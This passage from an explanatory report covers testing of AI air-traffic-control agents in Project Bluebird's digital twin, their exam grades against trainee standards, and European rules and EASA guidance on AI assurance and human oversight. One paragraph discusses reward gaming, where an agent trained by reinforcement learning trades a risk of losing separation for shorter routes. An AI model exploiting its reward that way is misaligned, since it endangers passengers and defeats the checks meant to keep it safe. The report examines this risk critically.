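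Other agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training them takes many thousands of hours of simulated traffic. The twin can run a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so it can simulate 1,000 hours of traffic in about 20 hours.

The twin scores agents on losses of separation, fuel use, directness of routes, compliance with agreements between sectors, and the number of instructions they issue. The number of instructions matters because agents trained by reinforcement learning often make constant small changes of heading or speed, which would be impractical to issue over the radio. One remedy is to combine several small changes into one instruction.

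The relative size of the rewards also affects safety. If a loss of separation deducted 100 points and each extra mile deducted one, an agent seeking the highest average score would accept a 1% chance of losing separation to save two miles. The team supplies rewards designed to be hard to exploit, but hasn't published reward weights that would show how its agents trade separation against distance.

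### Resolving a head-on conflict

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an agent that searches a list of standard solutions and simulates each one before using it. Mallard is designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided lanes. Each route has a centre lane and another lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. Aircraft must stay within 1 nautical mile of their lane, so an aircraft in one outer lane remains at least 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 nautical miles from an aircraft in the other.

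Suppose two aircraft at 33,000 feet are flying towards each other along the centre line at 450 knots each, 90 nautical miles apart, so they will meet in six minutes. Mallard simulates the current plans, finds the conflict and classifies it as head-on, with both aircraft level and at similar speeds. It traces the problem to the part of each plan that keeps the aircraft on the centre line. Its preferred solution is to move each aircraft into the lane to its left, which puts them on opposite sides of the centre line. The change takes about a minute with a 30-degree turn.

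Before issuing these instructions, Mallard simulates all the traffic in the sector for the next hour, with different winds and slower responses from pilots. It also simulates a loss of radio contact in which every aircraft follows its last instruction for 15 minutes. If a lane change creates a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to resolve that too, making up to three successive changes. If this fails, it goes back and tries having one of the original aircraft descend, then having one climb. It accepts the first safe plan it finds, even if another would save more fuel.

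The aircraft return to the centre line after they have passed each other, not at a fixed time, so a strong headwind can't make them turn back too early. The lanes also help if the radio fails, because an aircraft keeps following its lane, while one told to fly a heading may continue into other traffic.

This checking requires a lot of computing. Mallard is meant to repeat its whole cycle every few seconds, but at 50 times real speed, one simulation of the next hour would take 72 seconds. It would need much faster simulations, and its developers plan to test several solutions at once.

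If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts a controller. The developers count this as a failure in tests. In service, this fallback would leave the controller with the conflicts that were hardest for the software to resolve, possibly with little time to study them. Mallard has resolved conflicts in a few simple scenarios, but its developers have not published results from a full exam.

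### Testing agents against the standard for trainees

NATS's basic course for new controllers lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues reproduced these exercises in the twin for the agents' developers to use, but held back the exam exercises.

In January 2025 Hawk and Falcon each controlled traffic in three 30-minute exam exercises. An instructor watched each exercise, graded the agent's skills on a four-point scale and explained the grades in writing. A certified assessor then reviewed all the reports and gave the final grades. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. The team revised Hawk and tested it again in August.

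| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft failed to reach the heights agreed with the next sector. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. The developers changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft sooner, and in August every aircraft left the sector at the agreed height.

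Falcon failed on safety even though its aircraft never lost separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose one aircraft is at 30,000 feet and needs to climb to 36,000, and another will cross its path in five minutes at 33,000. If the first climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, it will be 3,000 feet above the second when they cross. But if its pilots start a minute late and climb at 900 feet per minute, the gap will be only 600 feet. A careful controller would stop the climb at 32,000 feet until the other aircraft had passed. An agent that skipped this step might never lose separation in the exam, but it would be relying on the climb going as predicted. The assessor also recorded no loss of separation for Hawk, but noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

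In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS said the team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam. He blamed its failure on processing power rather than its design. Faster computing may well improve that agent's planning, but Hawk was still unsatisfactory on safety in August, when its planning was already good enough.

To check the grading, the team asked at least seven instructors to score each of 19 recorded exercises, some controlled by trainees and others by agents. Agreement among the instructors was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Their scores were about as consistent for agents as for trainees. These results are good evidence that the grades measure something real, although instructors could still disagree about a borderline case.

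The exam is a small sample. By the arithmetic applied earlier to SMART's reroutes, 90 minutes without a loss of separation rules out only loss rates above about one every half hour. Examiners can accept such a short test for trainees because they know how people's skills usually carry over to new traffic, and because more training follows, but they have no comparable experience with agents. The paper describes only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones in August, after its developers had read detailed comments on its first attempt.

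### Recorded traffic and live data

Karp and Iannotta describe an earlier trial that used recorded traffic. An agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the sector above and then commented on the agent's performance. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but their article gives no scores.

The partners planned a shadow trial with live data for 2026. The agent would receive the positions of real aircraft but send instructions only to simulated copies of them, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. Data would flow only out of the operations room, so the agent could not affect real flights.

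In January 2026 Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to live data and was still developing the twin's ability to handle it. Neither the January papers nor NATS's official page, *Project Bluebird*, reports that the shadow trial has taken place. NATS has already used the twin, however, to assess people applying to become controllers.

A shadow trial would test whether an agent can cope with real arrivals, weather and late data. It would provide less evidence about what happens after the agent gives an instruction, because only the twin's model then determines how the simulated aircraft behaves. If the agent turns a simulated aircraft 10 degrees and the real one flies straight on at 450 knots, they will be 13 nautical miles apart after ten minutes.

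### What simulation can and cannot show

Simulation lets researchers repeat a difficult situation hundreds of times with different winds and climb rates, without putting anyone at risk. These tests can reveal that an agent is unsafe, but they can't show that it is safe in situations the twin simulates badly or leaves out. If the agent plans with the same model used to test it, both the plan and the test can also contain the same errors. For example, if the twin overestimates how fast heavy aircraft climb, the agent may leave too little room and the test won't expose the error.

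Rare events are a weak point. The team has to set up radio failures, airspace incursions and losses of cabin pressure by hand, and it aims to keep emergency flights out of the twin's data. Language models can generate extra traffic scenarios from written requests, and the team plans to add unexpected events such as storms, but researchers can only request events they have thought of.

Pilots don't always follow instructions. The digital twin can delay an instruction or change it to imitate a misunderstanding, but Mallard's design assumes that aircraft do as instructed. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended without the controller knowing. An exam in which every crew complied would not test how an agent handles such a case.

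The exam also didn't test radio communication. Agents send text in a fixed format, can instruct several aircraft at once, and don't have to check that pilots repeat instructions correctly. On a real frequency, only one person can speak at a time. If each instruction and its reply take ten seconds, five take 50 seconds, and an aircraft at 450 knots travels about 6 nautical miles in that time. A plan that works when all five instructions arrive at once could fail if the last crew has to wait.

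None of the exams tested handing control to a person. Keane and colleagues suggest that the twin could alert an agent when traffic no longer resembles the data behind its predictions, so that the agent could hand over control. The controller would then need to understand the traffic and the agent's unfinished plans, perhaps during an emergency. To test this, researchers would need to have controllers take over without warning, then measure how long the controllers needed and what they missed.

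How often people would have to take over depends on the agent's role. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) say an agent could control a sector under supervision, or recommend instructions that a controller accepts or rejects. British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, so supervisors would probably need regular shifts without the agent. Procter and Rouncefield also found that controllers take more shortcuts with colleagues whose style they know and work more cautiously with unfamiliar ones. A controller working next to an agent's sector would need to learn how the agent handles traffic, and might have to relearn it after each software update.

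### A German digital controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested this kind of teamwork more directly with DIRC, a digital controller that performs some tasks independently and coordinates the division of work with a human controller. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that in simulations, these teams handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum.

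For a sector with a limit of 40 flights an hour, that would mean 50. The article doesn't report how many controllers took part or how often aircraft came too close, so the result is hard to compare with Bluebird's exam grades. It also doesn't report what happened if DIRC stopped working at the higher traffic level.

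## European rules on AI and human oversight in air traffic management

A European Union air navigation provider must show that a change is safe before it puts an agent like Hawk or DIRC, or even a modest traffic forecast, into service. These providers run air traffic control or related services such as flow management. The duty applies whether the software learns from data or follows hand-written rules, and in late 2026 it is still the main legal control on learned models in European air traffic management. The rules specific to AI are mostly proposals, and the EU's AI Act applies to air traffic mainly through aviation law.

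### The duty to assess every change

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 governs changes to a provider's functional system, meaning its people, procedures and equipment. The provider must notify its supervising authority, usually the national aviation authority, of each planned change. If the authority decides to review the change, the provider must wait for approval before using it.

A provider that controls aircraft has to identify the hazards of a change, analyse the risks and set safety criteria, much as the FAA's process requires in the United States. Its assessment must cover planned degraded modes as well as normal operation. The provider must then document an argument that the change will meet the criteria and continue to meet them, and specify what it will monitor afterwards.

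Providers that don't control aircraft have a narrower duty, which is to show that the changed system will behave as specified, and only as specified, in a stated context. Two organisations could therefore have to show different things about the same forecasting model. EUROCONTROL's Network Manager would have to show that the forecasts were as accurate as it had specified, and a control centre using them would have to show that its sectors stayed safe when the forecasts were wrong.

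EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) sets out an accepted way to meet the duty for software, which includes showing that the software meets its requirements. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They can't do this for a neural network, because thousands of numbers together determine every output and no line of code implements a requirement such as "count the flights that will skip this sector". The duty still applies, but the provider needs another kind of evidence.

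Retraining also changes the functional system, even if nobody edits the program. A provider that retrained its forecasting model every month would need a procedure, agreed with its authority, for showing that each new version was still good enough.

### Approving the equipment

Two further regulations from 2023 deal with equipment. As EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) explains, Regulation 2023/1768 covers the certification and declaration of equipment, and Regulation 2023/1769 covers the approval of organisations that design or produce it.

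EASA certifies equipment that helps controllers talk to pilots or keep aircraft separated. For much navigation and surveillance equipment, an approved manufacturer declares that the design complies. Other equipment, including flow-management software, needs a statement of compliance, which the air navigation service provider can issue itself. A conflict detector based on machine learning would therefore probably need certification, and a sector forecast only a statement of compliance.

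EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) acknowledged that the scope needed clarification and that the link between the equipment and a provider's functional system was "not obvious". Product approval can't replace the provider's own assessment, because a forecasting model trained at one centre may do badly at another, and the supervisors there may use it differently.

### EASA's levels of AI

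EASA classifies AI by how people and software share decisions. It described four levels in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information without a direct user or a link to decisions | Sorting archived traffic records |
| 1 | Gives a person information or advice | A sector forecast shown to a supervisor |
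| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Software that combines two sectors unless the supervisor objects |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | An agent that controls a sector and calls a person only when it needs help |

Level 2 includes cooperation, in which the software carries out set tasks towards a person's goal, and collaboration, also called human–AI teaming, in which the person and the software pursue a shared goal. DLR's digital controller, which coordinates the division of work with a human colleague, looks closer to collaboration.

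EASA's AI level doesn't measure how dangerous a system's failure would be. A Level 1 conflict detector that misses two converging aircraft could do far more harm than a Level 2 program that sends airlines routine delay updates. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the output.

### What EASA wants developers to show

Under EASA's approach, a developer first defines the range of traffic, weather, airspace and data quality in which people may use the model. The training and test data must then represent that range. If it includes thunderstorms, a dataset with only three stormy afternoons is probably not enough.

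Learning assurance takes the place of tracing requirements to code. It requires evidence at each stage, from collecting and labelling the data to training and testing the model. Engineers then retest the finished software on the system that will run it, because converting a model for operational use can change its outputs. They also have to show that the software works on new cases and that small disturbances in the input don't cause large errors.

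Different people need different explanations of a model's output. An investigator may need to reconstruct why the model predicted 34 flights on a particular day, while a supervisor needs to know within seconds whether to believe the number on the screen. The human-factors requirements cover training, responsibility, alerts, and how a person overrides the system and recovers from a failure. Once the system is in use, the provider has to monitor it for worsening performance and distribution shift.

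Some doubt about a model usually remains after the earlier stages, so EASA's guidance adds another, safety risk mitigation, in which the developer limits the harm from errors that testing may have missed. For a traffic forecast, this could mean displaying the ordinary flight-plan count beside the forecast and warning the supervisor when the two differ widely.

### What is still a proposal

EASA published NPA 2025-07, its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and sets out requirements common to all of aviation. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each field. Its terms of reference list Regulation 2017/373, both 2023 equipment regulations and the rules on controllers' licences among the regulations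 to adapt. In September 2026 EASA still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

Meanwhile, EASA uses its concept papers as guidance. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying them to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. EASA (2026) opened a newer draft for comment until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, which some of Project Bluebird's agents use.

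The industry standard also appears to be late. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, and its American counterpart, SAE International, have been preparing it through a joint committee since 2019. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will set out a common process for developing and approving learned systems. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's annual report from that month (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

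Even the finished standard may not cover every method. The EUROCAE working group plans a separate report, due in June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. For now, a provider and its authority have to agree on what evidence is enough, guided mainly by draft documents.

### How the AI Act reaches air traffic

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs third-party approval under EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or because its use is listed in Annex III.

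Annex I lists civil aviation in Section B, which covers sectors that keep their own approval systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the articles that apply directly to high-risk systems in these sectors: Article 6(1), on classification; Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests in real conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised testing schemes called regulatory sandboxes, apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

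The aviation entry in Section B refers to the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft and the equipment that controls them. Read literally, it leaves out the ground systems that air traffic controllers use. On that reading, those systems also wouldn't be high-risk under Article 6(1), because that article covers only products under the listed laws. The Act's general duties, such as supporting staff's understanding of AI, would apply to them directly, but the high-risk requirements would not.

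Annex III doesn't list air traffic management. Its entry on infrastructure covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The 2026 amendment did not change that list. A provider could still have a high-risk system, because Annex III includes software that evaluates job applicants, which would cover a program that scored candidates for controller training.

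The high-risk requirements reach air traffic through Article 108 of the *EU AI Act* (2024), which amends the EU's main aviation law so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes certain rules on AI safety components. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The original article covered the Commission's powers over air navigation providers and their equipment. The 2026 amendment added seven more provisions, including those on air traffic controllers and their training.

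The duty to "take into account" the requirements binds the Commission, not the provider, and leaves room to adapt them. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to adapt them. A provider will have to meet the adapted requirements only after the Commission and EASA put them into aviation rules.

The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An air navigation provider cannot tell from either date when AI-specific rules will bind it. The Commission's duty under Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, but the amendment sets no deadline for the resulting aviation rules, whereas the new requirements for machinery must apply by August 2028.

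The amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which could significantly affect planning tools. Systems used only for purposes such as service efficiency or performance optimisation no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier might describe a sector forecast as an efficiency tool, which seems reasonable if the centre keeps enough staff to handle unexpected traffic, but much less reasonable if it sends controllers home because the forecast is low.

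### A sector forecast shown to a supervisor

A control centre might give its supervisor a tool that uses machine learning to forecast how many flights will enter each sector over the next three hours. The supervisor uses the forecast to decide when to split busy sectors and when to combine quiet ones. The tool is Level 1, even if it also recommends a split, because the supervisor makes the decision and carries it out.

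The centre would notify its authority, assess the change and obtain or issue the right statement for the equipment. One of its safety criteria might be that sectors exceed their limits no more often than before the change. Under EASA's proposed approach, the centre's evidence would probably include the following.

| Area | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The sectors, traffic levels, weather and data feeds for which staff may use the forecast |
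| Data | Records that include storms and military exercises, with past flow restrictions marked |
| Learning assurance | Errors and missed overloads at each forecast horizon, on dates later than the training data |
| Explainability | A range for each forecast, the age of the data, any missing inputs, and the flights behind a sudden change |
| Human factors | Simulator sessions in which supervisors receive some wrong forecasts |
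| Monitoring | A log of forecasts, decisions and outcomes, and a limit at which the centre stops using the tool |

A test can have enough cases overall but too few from the conditions that matter most. If the tool must miss fewer than 5% of overloads, the centre needs 59 overloads with no misses to be 95% confident that it does. If only eight of those 59 happened in storms, the test rules out only miss rates above 31% for storms. The centre could collect more storm data or replay older storms. It could also exclude storms from the operating conditions, but supervisors would then lose the forecast when they most needed it.

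The supervisor remains responsible for the decision and needs a workable way to question the forecast. To do this, the supervisor has to know the forecast's operating conditions, compare it with the flight-plan count and the weather, and revert to the older method when data are missing. These duties take time. If the supervisor is also arranging breaks and answering calls from three neighbouring centres, the centre has to show that the checks still happen, because experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

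### When the tool acts unless the supervisor objects

The tool could instead notify the supervisor and then combine two quiet sectors five minutes later unless the supervisor presses a button to stop it. That would move it to Level 2, even if the forecasting model stayed the same. If nobody read the message, the sectors would merge instead of staying apart as before.

Suppose the tool proposes 20 mergers a day and 2% of them are wrong, or 146 a year. If supervisors must approve each merger and catch 80% of the wrong ones, 29 wrong mergers go ahead each year. If they can only object and catch half, 73 go ahead. The centre would have to measure how often its own supervisors catch wrong proposals, because an accuracy test of the model doesn't measure that.

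It would also need to show that five minutes is long enough on a busy shift, that the message reaches whoever is in charge, and that staff can separate the sectors again before traffic builds up. Separating them requires a free controller. A cautious design would let the tool prepare a split automatically but wait for approval before merging sectors, because a needless split mostly wastes staff time, while a wrong merger can overload a controller.

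If the centre no longer expected the supervisor to monitor each decision, and the tool alerted the supervisor only when it detected a problem, the tool would move towards Level 3. Its ability to detect its own failures would then become part of the safety argument. NPA 2025-07 doesn't cover Level 3.

### Objections and EASA's replies

Testing can't directly establish very low failure rates. Suppose a learned conflict detector were allowed less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that it met this limit would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years of continuous use in 100 sectors. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, on a research project about approving machine learning, acknowledges that learning from data can make a system harder to trust in critical situations. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit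 Association, which represents pilots, has called "black box" systems unsuitable.

EASA combines several kinds of evidence, including tests in abnormal conditions, monitoring in service and measures that limit the harm from an error. This is convincing for a sector forecast, where a supervisor has time to notice a mistake and overloads happen often enough to be counted. It is less convincing for a conflict detector, unless an alert that doesn't rely on the same model or data remains in place.

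Cost is a more practical worry. The EASA guidance for Levels 1 and 2 alone runs to 283 pages, and a small provider may have few people who can judge a neural network. An expensive approval could also keep a worse tool in service. EUROCONTROL's PETA predicted arrival times better on average than the old system, so holding it back would mean relying on less accurate predictions. EASA says the effort should be proportionate. For example, it suggests that AI-based tools may not need separate qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. A supervisor's glance at a forecast wouldn't meet that condition, so this exception may save providers less than it appears to.

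Explainability is harder to define precisely. EASA wants explanations fit for "the safety and operational context", which is sensible but sets no pass mark for developers or inspectors to use. EASA would presumably say that a two-minute alert and a three-hour forecast need different explanations, so one fixed test would suit neither. But a provider could set a test for its own tool, for example that the explanation must help supervisors reject bad forecasts without rejecting many more good ones.

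Human oversight may still exist only on paper if the supervisor is legally responsible but has neither the time nor the information to disagree with the system. EASA warns in its September paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities question whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows that the agency has moved over-reliance from its ethics guidance to human factors, where a provider can test for it in a simulator. Article 14 of the AI Act, one of the requirements the Commission must take into account, also calls for systems that let people stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system.

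None of these texts sets a minimum time for a check or a minimum share of planted errors that supervisors must catch. An authority reviewing the sector forecast could still require such figures under Regulation 2017/373, because the provider's safety argument depends on them if it counts the supervisor as a safeguard.
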